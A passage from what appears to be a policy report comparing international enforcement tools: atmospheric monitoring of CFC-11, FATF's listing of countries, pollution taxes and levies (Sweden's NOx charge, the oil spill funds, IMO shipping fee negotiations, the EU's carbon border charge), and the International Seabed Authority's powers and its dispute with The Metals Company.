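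That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese officials inspected more than a thousand companies that summer but said they had found the gas at only a few.

A year later, also in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China. They used measurements from the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, both downwind of China, and ran weather models backwards to see where the polluted air had come from. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for 40 to 60% of the global rise.

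The fund had promised China $150 million to end CFC production. China tightened its checks on plants that make the raw material for CFC-11 and prosecuted at least one foam maker. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, according to a second paper by Montzka and colleagues in 2021. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found in the same year that emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their earlier level, and that this decline accounted for more than half of the global drop.

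Without the air samples, the official record would have shown full compliance. The scientists needed nobody's permission to collect them, and the Chinese government could not easily dismiss results from two separate networks. But the method was slow, and the rise had gone on for about five years before anyone published it. The method could identify a region but not a factory, and it did not locate the rest of the increase because large parts of the world had no stations near enough. The parties never made a formal finding of non-compliance against China, and publicity and the government's own interest in controlling its companies seem to have been enough.

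### How a club without a treaty lists countries

The G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and after the attacks of September 2001 it took on terrorist financing too. It has about 40 members, including most large economies, and nine regional bodies apply its standards to nearly all other countries. Those standards are recommendations with no legal force. One of them asks countries to make banks check who their customers are and examine risky ones more closely.

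Officials from other governments visit each country about once a decade. They grade its laws from compliant to non-compliant and judge separately whether the laws work. In the current round, each country then gets a list of reforms with deadlines (FATF 2026). A country with enough failing grades automatically gets a closer review. If it makes too little progress, it goes on the "grey list" if it agrees to an action plan, or on the "black list" if its failings are serious enough for FATF to ask all governments to take precautions. FATF's members decide by consensus.

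FATF cannot fine anyone. The penalty comes from national law and the banks' own caution. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that British banks must make extra checks on any customer established in a black-listed country. Until June 2026, this duty also covered grey-listed countries.

Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a book on the lists, described why banks act on them in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. A bank that fails to screen its customers risks a large fine. Standard Chartered, for example, had to pay $1.1 billion for failures over money laundering and sanctions. There is no agreed way to measure a country's risk, so banks use the FATF list in their models. Customers in a listed country then face delays and higher costs, and some foreign banks stop dealing with the country. Its own banks then lobby for stricter regulation, which banks rarely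 do.

By the end of October 2026, FATF's black list had three countries and its grey list had 18. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list that month. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) lists the jurisdictions that remained.

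| List | Places | What FATF asks of other governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, with countermeasures | North Korea, Iran | Extra checks and restrictions, such as closing North Korean bank branches |
| Black | Myanmar | Extra checks in proportion to the risk |
| Grey | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, British Virgin Islands, Yemen | To take the findings into account, with no automatic extra checks |

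The black list can do little to a country already under heavy sanctions, as Iran shows. Iran has left most of its action plan undone since 2016, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA. Still, it sent FATF progress reports in January and September 2026.

### Does listing change laws?

Fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism in 2001. By 2009 about 20 had strong laws against it, and about six years later more than 100 did. FATF began its present system of lists in February 2010, and figures Morse presented at the UCLA Burkle Center suggest that the lists contributed to the increase. Five years on, almost every listed country had adopted a strong law, while an unlisted country had only about a 25% chance of having done so. Germany and Brazil, which FATF never listed, were slower than many listed countries.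 The countries that relied most on cross-border banking acted fastest, as one would expect if the pressure came through banks. Morse makes the same argument in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019).

The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because FATF chooses countries with weak laws and usually requires them to pass better ones before it takes them off the list. Still, the listed countries started out behind the others and overtook them within a few years, which is hard to explain without the lists.

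Economists disagree more about how much listing hurts. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that money coming into grey-listed countries fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, from the Inter-American Development Bank, puts the fall at 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Other researchers found no significant link between listing and bank lending, portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid. They argue that banks learn little from FATF's list because they already have many competing lists and can buy detailed reports on individual customers.

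If they are right, governments change their laws out of fear of a penalty that hardly exists. That would still be a form of enforcement, but the fear could fade if enough countries stayed on the grey list for years without harm.

### Paper compliance, poor countries and powerful ones

A country can pass the laws that FATF's standards require without applying them. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that register companies for clients identify the real owner, as the standards require. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies, they sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Firms in rich countries complied less often than firms in tax havens.

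Even the effect on terrorism is uncertain. Morse said that countries with strong laws suffer fewer attacks afterwards, but their governments may be taking other measures at the same time. There is no good data on the effect on money laundering. Federici, in *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations*, argues that evaluators also expect too much, because they treat weak government as background when it is often the reason the laws fail. Syria and Yemen, both on the grey list since 2010, fit that description, because bank supervision is hard to reform during a civil war.

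The pressure also falls on people who have not laundered money. Morse pointed out that Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now often have one, which can charge what it likes, and that for a while no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Stricter rules on bank capital were partly to blame. FATF tells banks not to cut off whole countries, and in 2024 it decided to list the poorest countries only if they pose a significant risk. But banks face no penalty for cutting off a whole country, and they may face a large one for serving a money launderer.

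The charge that FATF spares the powerful is harder to settle. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for failing to identify who owns companies, yet the country has never been on either list. Congress later required companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American ones. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but has never listed it, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden 2022) counts at least 18 American allies that have been on the grey list, so being an American ally evidently does not protect a country from listing, though being a financial centre that banks cannot do without probably does.

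### What exclusion needed in each case

Both regimes controlled something that outsiders could not easily get elsewhere. In the 1980s a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and were also developing the substitutes. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the CFCs. In finance, a bank in Manila needs a partner bank in New York to make payments in dollars. The most advanced AI chips, which very few companies can make, are the nearest equivalent for a regulator of AI.

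Control weakens when outsiders can supply themselves. That is why the ozone treaty's members had to pay China and India, and why FATF worries about cryptocurrency, which many countries still don't regulate.

Exclusion also cost little for those who had to carry it out. Chemical companies preparing to sell substitutes lost little from a ban on trading CFCs, and a large bank gives up very little profit when it drops customers in Vanuatu. Neither regime has used exclusion against a major economy. During the CFC-11 affair, the parties never moved to suspend China's trading rights, although the treaty allowed it. A regulator that relied on exclusion could expect to discipline small and medium-sized countries, but it would need to pay or persuade the largest ones.

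The two regimes differ in how easily they can end a punishment. The parties to the ozone treaty can lift a trade ban by a vote. FATF can take a country off its list, but it cannot order banks to return. Morse recalled that many companies stayed away from Iran even after governments had eased their sanctions. A government that expects banks to stay away even after it is delisted has less incentive to reform.

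## Pollution taxes and international levies

Unlike exclusion, which shuts a country out altogether, a pollution tax lets the polluter continue but charges it for every unit of pollution. The tax also raises money, so an international body with its own tax would depend less on dues that members can withhold.

### A charge equal to the harm

The British economist Arthur Pigou set out the idea behind pollution taxes in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A factory that dirties the air pays for its coal and labour but not for its neighbours' illnesses, so it pollutes too much. The remedy is to tax each unit of pollution at the cost of the harm done by one more unit.

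Suppose each tonne of a pollutant does $50 of harm. A factory emits 100 tonnes, and cutting the first would cost it $1, the second $2, and so on. If the regulator charges $50 per tonne, the factory cuts 50 tonnes and stops, because cutting the 51st would cost $51 and save only $50 in tax. It then pays $2,500 on the remaining 50 tonnes. Cutting the 51st tonne would also be a net loss to society, because it would cost more than the harm it prevents. The regulator can get this result without knowing the factory's costs, but it needs to know how much harm each tonne does.

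In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared a pollution tax with a cap like the one in the EU's carbon market. A tax fixes the price and leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a cap does the opposite. If harm rises gently with each tonne, the tax is safer, because a cap set too low could force very expensive cuts. If harm jumps beyond some point, the cap is safer. A tax is therefore a poor way to keep a technology below a catastrophic threshold, since a rich firm could pay the tax and cross it.

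Any such tax needs a reliable measurement of what each polluter emits and an authority that can make the polluter pay. An international body has to rely on national governments' tax offices and courts to collect it.

### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Since 1992, Sweden has charged operators of large boilers and gas turbines for emitting nitrogen oxides, which cause acid rain and smog. The rate was 40 kronor per kilogram until 2008, when it rose to 50. A boiler's emissions depend on how it burns its fuel as well as on the fuel itself, so officials cannot calculate them from fuel bills, and plants have to measure them continuously. The equipment was expensive, and the charge at first covered only plants producing at least 50 gigawatt-hours of energy a year, a threshold that fell to 25 by 1997. A plant that does not measure its emissions pays for a standard amount well above normal, which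 makes measuring cheaper.

Almost all the money goes back to the plants in proportion to the energy they produce:

net payment = rate × (plant's emissions − average emissions per unit of energy × plant's energy output)

If emissions across all plants average 0.4 kg per megawatt-hour and the rate is 40 kronor per kilogram, a plant that produces 100,000 megawatt-hours gets back 1.6 million kronor. A plant with that output that emits 0.3 kg per megawatt-hour pays 1.2 million and gains 400,000, while one that emits 0.6 kg pays 2.4 million and loses 800,000.

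The share of these plants with equipment or methods to reduce nitrogen oxides rose from 7% in 1992 to 62% a year later. By the late 2000s, emissions per unit of energy had roughly halved. Total emissions fell much less, because the plants produced more energy and the scheme expanded to include smaller ones. Many plants also had emission limits in their permits, so the charge cannot account for all of the improvement.

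The refund made a high rate politically possible, since the industry as a whole lost almost nothing. In the early 2000s France charged about a hundredth as much for the same gas. A refunded charge can change behaviour, but it leaves the regulator no money to pay inspectors.

### How oil companies pay for tanker spills

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, based in London, already collect money from companies around the world. They compensate fishermen, hotels and clean-up crews when a tanker spill costs more than the shipowner has to pay. The first fund began work in 1978. The main one today operates under a 1992 treaty with about 120 parties. Victims of a single spill can receive up to roughly $280 million in total, including the shipowner's share.

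A company has to contribute if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year in a member state. That is about half the cargo of a very large tanker. Each government reports these companies and their tonnages. The members then decide how much the fund needs, and its secretariat divides that sum by the total tonnage to get a rate per tonne and invoices the companies directly. If the members wanted £15 million and companies had received 1.5 billion tonnes, the rate would be a penny a tonne, and a refinery that received 10 million tonnes would owe £100,000.

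The fund's treaty requires each member state to make the companies' duty to pay part of national law, with penalties if necessary. Late payers owe interest, and the fund can sue them in their own country's courts. A government does not have to pay on a company's behalf unless it has volunteered to. This arrangement works well, and arrears are normally a very small share of what the fund invoices.

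Missing reports are a bigger problem than unpaid contributions. If a government doesn't report a company, the fund never invoices that company, and companies elsewhere pay its share. In most years about two dozen governments are behind with their reports, although many of them have little or no oil to declare. The treaty makes a government liable for any loss the fund suffers because of its failure to report. The fund's members have also decided to withhold compensation from public authorities in states with overdue reports. This penalty affects only states that have had a spill, and the fund still pays private victims there.

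The charge is closer to compulsory insurance than to a pollution tax in Pigou's sense, because a company that hires safe tankers pays the same rate as one that hires unsafe ones. This helps explain why governments accept it, since the sums are small and every coastal member gets protection in return. The fund also operates without two of the largest oil importers, as the United States runs its own scheme and China has joined only for Hong Kong.

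### The Net-Zero Framework for shipping

Countries have been negotiating a much larger levy at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. Its Net-Zero Framework would amend the ship-pollution treaty MARPOL. According to IMO (2025), the framework would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85% of international shipping's carbon dioxide.

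The framework sets a fuel standard based on how many grams of greenhouse gas a ship causes per megajoule of energy it uses, counting emissions from both producing and burning the fuel. A ship can therefore comply by changing its fuel but not by sailing less. Each year has two targets, set relative to the 2008 average of 93.3 grams per megajoule. In the approved text, they were 4% and 17% below that average for 2028, and 30% and 43% below it for 2035.

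| Ship's emissions per unit of energy | What its owner owes |
| --- | --- |
| Below the stricter target | Nothing, and the ship earns surplus units that it can save or sell |
| Between the two targets | $100 for each tonne above the stricter target |
| Above the weaker target | $100 for each tonne between the targets, plus $380 for each tonne above the weaker one |

The tonnes come from a simple formula:

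shortfall = (ship's emissions per unit of energy − target) × energy used

The two targets for 2028 are 89.6 and 77.4 grams per megajoule. A ship on ordinary fuel oil might emit 95.6 grams, 6 more than the weaker target. If it used 1.67 billion megajoules in the year, or about 42,000 tonnes of oil, it would exceed that target by 10,000 tonnes of emissions and owe $380 on each, or $3.8 million. It would also owe $100 on each of the roughly 20,300 tonnes between the two targets, another $2 million. The total is about $140 per tonne of fuel. The owner could reduce the bill by covering the 10,000 tonnes with surplus units from a cleaner ship, if they cost less than $380 each.

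The payments would go into a new IMO fund. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, puts the expected revenue at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Even the lower figure is about two hundred times the IMO's annual budget. The fund would reward ships that use very clean fuels, pay for research, training and infrastructure in developing countries, and help poor and low-lying states that the rules harm.

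Shipowners would pay the fund directly, as oil companies do after a spill. A ship's flag state, where it is registered, would check the ship's figures, and the IMO would keep an account for each ship. Port officials could detain a ship without the right papers, as they already do under MARPOL. The measurement is good, and collection would probably work because owners generally need their ships to enter foreign ports.

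### From approval to postponement

On 11 April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16. The roll call in IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session* shows that China, India, Brazil, Japan and most EU countries voted for it, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran voted against. 24 states abstained, including Tuvalu, Fiji and other Pacific island states that had wanted a flat charge on every tonne. The United States had pulled out of the talks and is not on the list.

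Approval needed only a simple majority, but adoption, planned for that October, needs two-thirds of the treaty's parties present and voting. The new rules would then take effect automatically 16 months later unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's shipping tonnage, objected. No single state has a veto, but Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register nearly half of world tonnage, so a few small states could come close to blocking the rules.

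The United States returned in October to stop the adoption. It threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed a global fee, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). American ministers also spoke of extra port fees for those countries' ships. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to postpone the decision, and the committee voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for 12 months. *Talks on net zero shipping framework shelved* (Mishra, 2025) described the divisions as sharp. China voted for the delay. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, broke with the rest of the EU and abstained.

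The framework won 80% of the votes cast in April, but six months later fewer than half of those voting opposed delaying it. The two votes were on different questions, and some governments may just have wanted more time. Still, the draft changed little between April and October, so the American threats are the most likely reason for much of the shift.

### The second deferral

The committee met again in spring 2026. Lloyd's Register's *MEPC 84 summary report* (2026) found that no compromise was yet possible between governments that wanted to adopt the draft almost unchanged and those that wanted the rules to wait for the market in clean fuels. The draft still had support, however. Schuler reported that at technical talks that September, 38 of the countries that spoke backed a carbon price and 17 opposed it.

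Another working group met in the last week of November and did not agree on a text. Some delegations now argued that MARPOL's air pollution rules could not include compulsory payments at all, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). When the full committee opened on 30 November, it reassigned 4 December, the day set aside for the adoption vote, to ordinary business, so there would be no vote that week.

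American pressure continued during the meeting. *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026), a Maritime Executive article citing the Financial Times, reports that Laura DiBella, chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework. Large flag states joined the opposition.

The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote because he thought forcing a decision could complicate later work on guidelines and verification (Gao 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His argument has some merit, because the system relies on flag states to check ships and on ports to detain them, and a government that has lost a vote may not do either diligently. But not voting also gives a determined minority something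 close to a veto.

The members left London with a three-page outline, which Dominguez stressed was "not agreed text". Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes. First, a single target would replace the two, then split into two at a later date that the outline leaves open. Second, a shipowner who missed the target could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. This idea came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The outline allows "investments with returns", so an owner might profit from missing a target. A delegate told Carbon Brief that owners would choose commercially attractive projects and that small islands would benefit last. If that is right, the payment would no longer be a levy in any useful sense, because the payer would keep control of the money.

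Negotiators will turn the outline into a legal text at talks from 31 March to 6 April 2027, and the committee will meet for a day on 8 April. Its next full session runs from 11 to 14 October. According to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*, the committee could then hold the adjourned adoption meeting on 15 October. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and ships would first have to comply in 2030.

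### What each side wants

The United States rejects any global carbon levy. It proposes a voluntary reward scheme that would also cover liquefied natural gas, a fossil fuel, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Liberia warn that a carbon price would make transport more expensive and hit remote economies hardest. The objection is serious because Pacific islands import almost everything by sea. Yet several of the most remote countries want a stronger charge, partly because they expect to need the money.

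Liberia also wants the limits to depend on whether clean fuels are available and affordable. Its proposal would largely replace payments to the fund with surplus units that ships could trade, save or borrow. Like Sweden's refund, this would keep most of the money within the industry, and it would leave very little for poor countries. A version of it might be easier for governments to accept.

European governments, including Norway's, and Pacific governments answer that without a firm price on emissions, nobody will invest in fuels that cost more than oil. Ships last about 25 years, so an oil-burning ship ordered in 2027 could still be at sea in 2050, the IMO's target date for net-zero emissions. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, adds in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) that the crisis in the Strait of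 Hormuz has shown the danger of relying on oil. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

The main obstacle has been governments that export oil, above all one that could punish supporters of the charge in its own ports and through its banks, rather than the companies that would have to pay. Such threats worked at the IMO before the charge became law, whereas in the airline dispute foreign governments used them against a charge that was already law. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said it was disappointed by the delay and wanted certainty before its members spent billions on new ships. It would also like one global charge to replace regional ones.

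### Charging at the border

States that want a carbon price can still apply one to whatever enters their own territory. Since 2024 the EU has charged large ships for half their emissions on voyages between its ports and foreign ones. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism, in force since January 2026 after a trial period of reporting, puts a carbon price on imported iron, steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity.

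An EU importer of these goods has to buy certificates for the greenhouse gases released in making them, at a price that follows the EU's own carbon market. The first certificates go on sale in February 2027, for goods imported in 2026. The importer can deduct any carbon price that the producer has already paid at home:

charge = emissions from making the goods × (EU carbon price − carbon price paid abroad)

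Suppose a firm imports 1,000 tonnes of steel whose production released 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At an EU carbon price of €70 a tonne, the full border charge would be €140,000, or €100,000 if the steelmaker had already paid €20 a tonne at home. Importers will not pay the full charge until 2034, because European producers still get some allowances free and the EU is phasing in the charge as it withdraws them.

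EU officials have no right to enter a steelworks in India, but the producer can hire an accredited verifier and pass the emissions figures to its European customer. If it does not, the importer generally has to use a default figure, which is marked up to exceed average emissions. As with Sweden's boilers, a producer that is cleaner than the default gains by having its emissions measured. Importers that surrender too few certificates pay the same penalty per tonne as European factories, and European courts have jurisdiction over them.

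The border charge also gives other governments a reason to tax carbon themselves. If Türkiye charges its steelmakers for emissions, it keeps money that would otherwise go to European treasuries on their exports to Europe. In 2025, Türkiye passed a law to create its own emissions market, partly because of the border charge.

India and China call the EU's carbon charge on imports protectionist. They also argue that it breaks the UN climate treaty's principle that rich countries should carry more of the burden. Russia brought a complaint against it at the WTO in May 2025. The EU replies that it treats imports as it treats its own factories, and WTO rules allow some trade restrictions to protect the environment. Its legal case is fairly good as long as the charge on imports matches the one on its factories. The complaint about fairness is harder to answer, because the mechanism sets aside none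 of the revenue for countries like Mozambique, which has long sold much of its aluminium to Europe and has done very little to warm the planet.

The EU's carbon border charge may also cut fewer emissions than it appears to. A company with one clean steelworks and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without changing how it makes either. The charge also does not apply to most Chinese steel, because it never leaves China. Europe is still open to pressure from its largest customers. After American complaints about the burden on smaller firms, the European Commission promised in an August 2025 trade deal with the United States to work on "additional flexibilities" in how it applies the charge.

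## The seabed regulator: all three powers on paper

Governments agreed on a levy for seabed mining in 1982, though they are still arguing about one for shipping. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, to control all mining of the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. The convention calls this region the Area and declares its minerals the common heritage of mankind. On paper, the Authority can inspect mining sites, penalise companies and take a share of what they produce. Neither the nuclear nor the chemical inspectorate has all three powers.

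Nobody has yet mined the Area commercially. Companies mainly want polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The richest known field, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, lies between Hawaii and Mexico, under more than four kilometres of water.

### Contracts, inspections and fines

A company that wants to work in the Area needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the Authority. The sponsor has to pass suitable laws and supervise the company. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the convention's court for mining, advised that a sponsor that does this with proper care is not liable for damage the company causes, and that poor states owe the same care as rich ones.

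Nauru, a Pacific island of about 12,000 people, prompted that opinion. It sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which belongs to a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. Tonga sponsors a sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML). Critics compare these arrangements to shipowners' flags of convenience, because a very small government will struggle to supervise a mining company that brings it income.

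Article 153 of the convention gives the Authority the right "to inspect all installations in the Area" that contractors use for their work there. Unlike the IAEA, which needs an invitation for a special inspection, the Authority can inspect without one. The convention also provides for a staff of inspectors. In practice, the Authority has a few dozen employees in Kingston and supervises exploration mainly by reading contractors' annual reports.

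Under Annex III, the Authority may suspend or end a contract only if the contractor has ignored a binding ruling or, despite warnings, has committed serious, persistent and wilful violations of the contract's fundamental terms or the rules. It may fine contractors for lesser violations in proportion to their seriousness. Except for emergency orders to protect the sea, it must give the contractor a chance to go to court before it carries out any penalty. A contractor in breach therefore has the same incentive to delay as a government in a trade dispute.

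Contractors and the Authority can sue each other in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, whose 11 judges come from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. The judges can decide whether the Authority has broken a contract or misused its power, but they may not replace its judgement with their own or strike down its rules. Under Article 39 of Annex VI, every member state must enforce the Chamber's decisions as it would those of its own highest court. If the Chamber ordered a contractor to pay $10 million and the contractor had that much in a German bank, a German court would have to help collect it. The International Court of Justice has no such support from national courts. Nobody has tested the clause, because the Chamber has not yet issued a final judgment against a contractor.

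The Authority has less power over states. The Assembly, where all members sit, can suspend a member's rights only after the Chamber has found gross and persistent violations. A member two years behind with its dues is supposed to lose its vote. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records that 49 members were that far behind and six of them had never paid anything.

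### What industrial states won in 1994

The United States refused to sign the convention in 1982, mainly because of its chapter on mining. It had passed its own mining law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, in 1980. Britain, West Germany, France, Japan and others passed similar laws, and these countries agreed not to license overlapping sites. By the early 1990s the convention was about to take effect with hardly any industrial states in it, which would have left the Authority with little money and few companies to regulate. An agreement of July 1994 changed the mining chapter to bring the industrial states in.

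| | Convention of 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments by miners | $1 million a year before production, then 5% of the metal's value, rising to 12% after ten years, or a lower rate plus a share of profits | Rates for the Authority to set later, similar to those for mines on land |
| The Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company | Members had to finance its first mine | It must start with joint ventures, and members owe it no money for a mine |
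| Technology | Contractors had to sell theirs to the Enterprise on fair terms if it could not buy it elsewhere | No such duty |
| Output | A ceiling on nickel production | No ceiling |

The agreement also changed how the Authority's 36-member Council votes. Three groups in the Council have only four members each: large consumers of the metals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters. Most important decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority of any group can block them, so three governments in one of the four-member groups can stop a fine.

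The voting rules make it much easier to approve a company's mining plan than to punish the company. If the Legal and Technical Commission, a panel of 41 experts, recommends a plan, the Council must accept it unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every group, reject it.

These concessions won over almost every industrial state except the United States, which had pushed hardest for them. President Clinton signed the agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it or on the convention. The United States can still take a Council seat among the large consumers if it joins.

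### A royalty that nobody pays yet

The Council has still not set the royalty. Around 2020 a working group of members considered several options with consultants from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One would take 2% of the value of the metal in the nodules for the first few years and 6% after that, plus 1% for an environmental fund. Under another, the rate would rise with metal prices.

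For a mine that produces $1 billion of metal a year, the annual royalty in the first option would be $20 million at first and $60 million later. Under the 1982 scale, it would have been $50 million and then $120 million. Shared equally among some 170 members, $60 million comes to only about $350,000 each. But even $20 million is more than the Authority's annual budget, so the royalty from a single mine could pay for a proper inspectorate.

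African governments have argued for a much larger share, partly because several of their countries mine the same metals on land and expect to lose sales. Contractors reply that investors will not finance a first mine in an untried industry if the royalty is high. Governments are also discussing an extra charge on contractors that pay little tax at home, so that these contractors have no advantage over those that pay more.

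For now the Authority lives mostly on members' dues and on flat yearly fees from contractors. Neither depends on how much anyone mines.

The convention contains a second levy, owed by states rather than companies. A coastal state that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must pay 1% of the value in the sixth year of production, rising by one percentage point a year to 7% from the twelfth year. A field that produces $1 billion of oil a year would owe nothing for five years, $10 million in the sixth and $70 million a year from the twelfth. The Authority distributes the money to other members. The treaty itself sets the rates, so the Council doesn't have to agree on them, but no payment has fallen due yet.

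### Thirty years without a mine

The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Each contract gives its holder the sole right to survey and test a stretch of seabed, normally for 15 years. Many of the holders are government agencies or state companies, including Chinese and Russian ones.

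The contracts do not allow commercial mining, for which the Authority still has no finished rules. In 2021 Nauru used a clause in the 1994 agreement that gave the Council two years to complete them, and the Council missed the deadline. It again failed to finish them in July 2026, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported. The Council has to adopt the rules by consensus, and 46 countries now want a moratorium or a pause until scientists know more about life on the deep seabed. The matters still under negotiation include inspection, compliance, royalties and the sharing of benefits.

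The Authority has never fined a contractor or ended a contract for a breach, but it does name contractors whose performance worries the commission. In July 2026, the commission told the Council that most contractors were doing satisfactory work but that many had spent much less than they had promised. The contractors blamed the missing rules for this. That excuse is plausible and makes a penalty for slow work hard to justify.

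Critics have also questioned the Authority's independence. Michael Lodge, its Secretary-General until the end of 2024, appeared in a promotional video for the company that later became The Metals Company. In 2022 the New York Times reported that the Authority had given that company data on sites reserved for developing countries. In 2023 the German government accused Lodge of taking sides in members' negotiations. Lodge and the Authority rejected the accusations. In 2024 the members elected Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, to replace him, by 79 votes to 34.

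Changing the leader does not remove the conflict of interest in the Authority's design. The Authority is supposed to protect the seabed, collect a share of the proceeds from mining it and, through the Enterprise, mine it. A levy on output generally gives a regulator some reason to want more of it, and this levy would apply before anyone knows how much harm the mining does. The commission that judges mining plans also does much of its work in closed meetings. *Beyond the Mining Code* (Hong 2026) describes attention shifting from the text of the rules to whether the Authority's institutions can inspire confidence.

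### The Metals Company turns to Washington

The Metals Company had hoped for the Authority's first mining contract, according to Space Daily. In March 2025, just before the last day of a Council meeting, it announced it would apply for American permission instead. Carvalho warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies in April to speed up seabed mining under the 1980 act, including in international waters. The company's American subsidiary applied within days.

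Its proposed sites overlap substantially with the areas that NORI and TOML hold from the Authority, as Antsygina points out in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*. Applications outside the convention also cover about 80,000 square kilometres, almost the area of Austria, that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise.

The United States regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and argues that a treaty it never joined cannot take that freedom away. Most other governments hold that nobody may appropriate the Area, and that this rule has become customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty. The American position is strong on the Authority's contracts and royalties, since those exist only by treaty. It is weaker on appropriation, because the United States voted in 1970 for a UN declaration that no state or person could acquire rights to the deep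 seabed that conflicted with a future international regime.

In July 2026 the members unanimously reaffirmed the Authority's exclusive mandate. France and Spain called unilateral mining contrary to international law, while China and Russia objected to the overlap with the reserved areas. Delegates also discussed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion. An American representative told the meeting that the United States had so far announced applications but approved none.

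By September 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US ocean agency, had certified the company's exploration application, the first such step under the act since Trump returned to office. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, claiming that NOAA had withheld studies and other documents the public had a right to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December on both its exploration licence and its mining permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). A second applicant, Deep Sea Minerals, passed an early stage of review in June, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals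 Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

### The Authority investigates, and its contractors sue

The Authority has no power over the American subsidiary, so it turned to the two sister companies, NORI and TOML. In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations. In March 2026 the commission singled out NORI and TOML and asked whether they had helped, directly or indirectly, to appropriate seabed resources outside the convention, and whether they had shared data from their contracts.

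NORI asked for the legal basis of the questions, and the commission's chair replied that the commission was not in session. On 5 June 2026 NORI sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, and TOML brought a parallel case. No contractor had sued the Authority before. NORI wanted the judges to halt the inquiry until they had decided the case.

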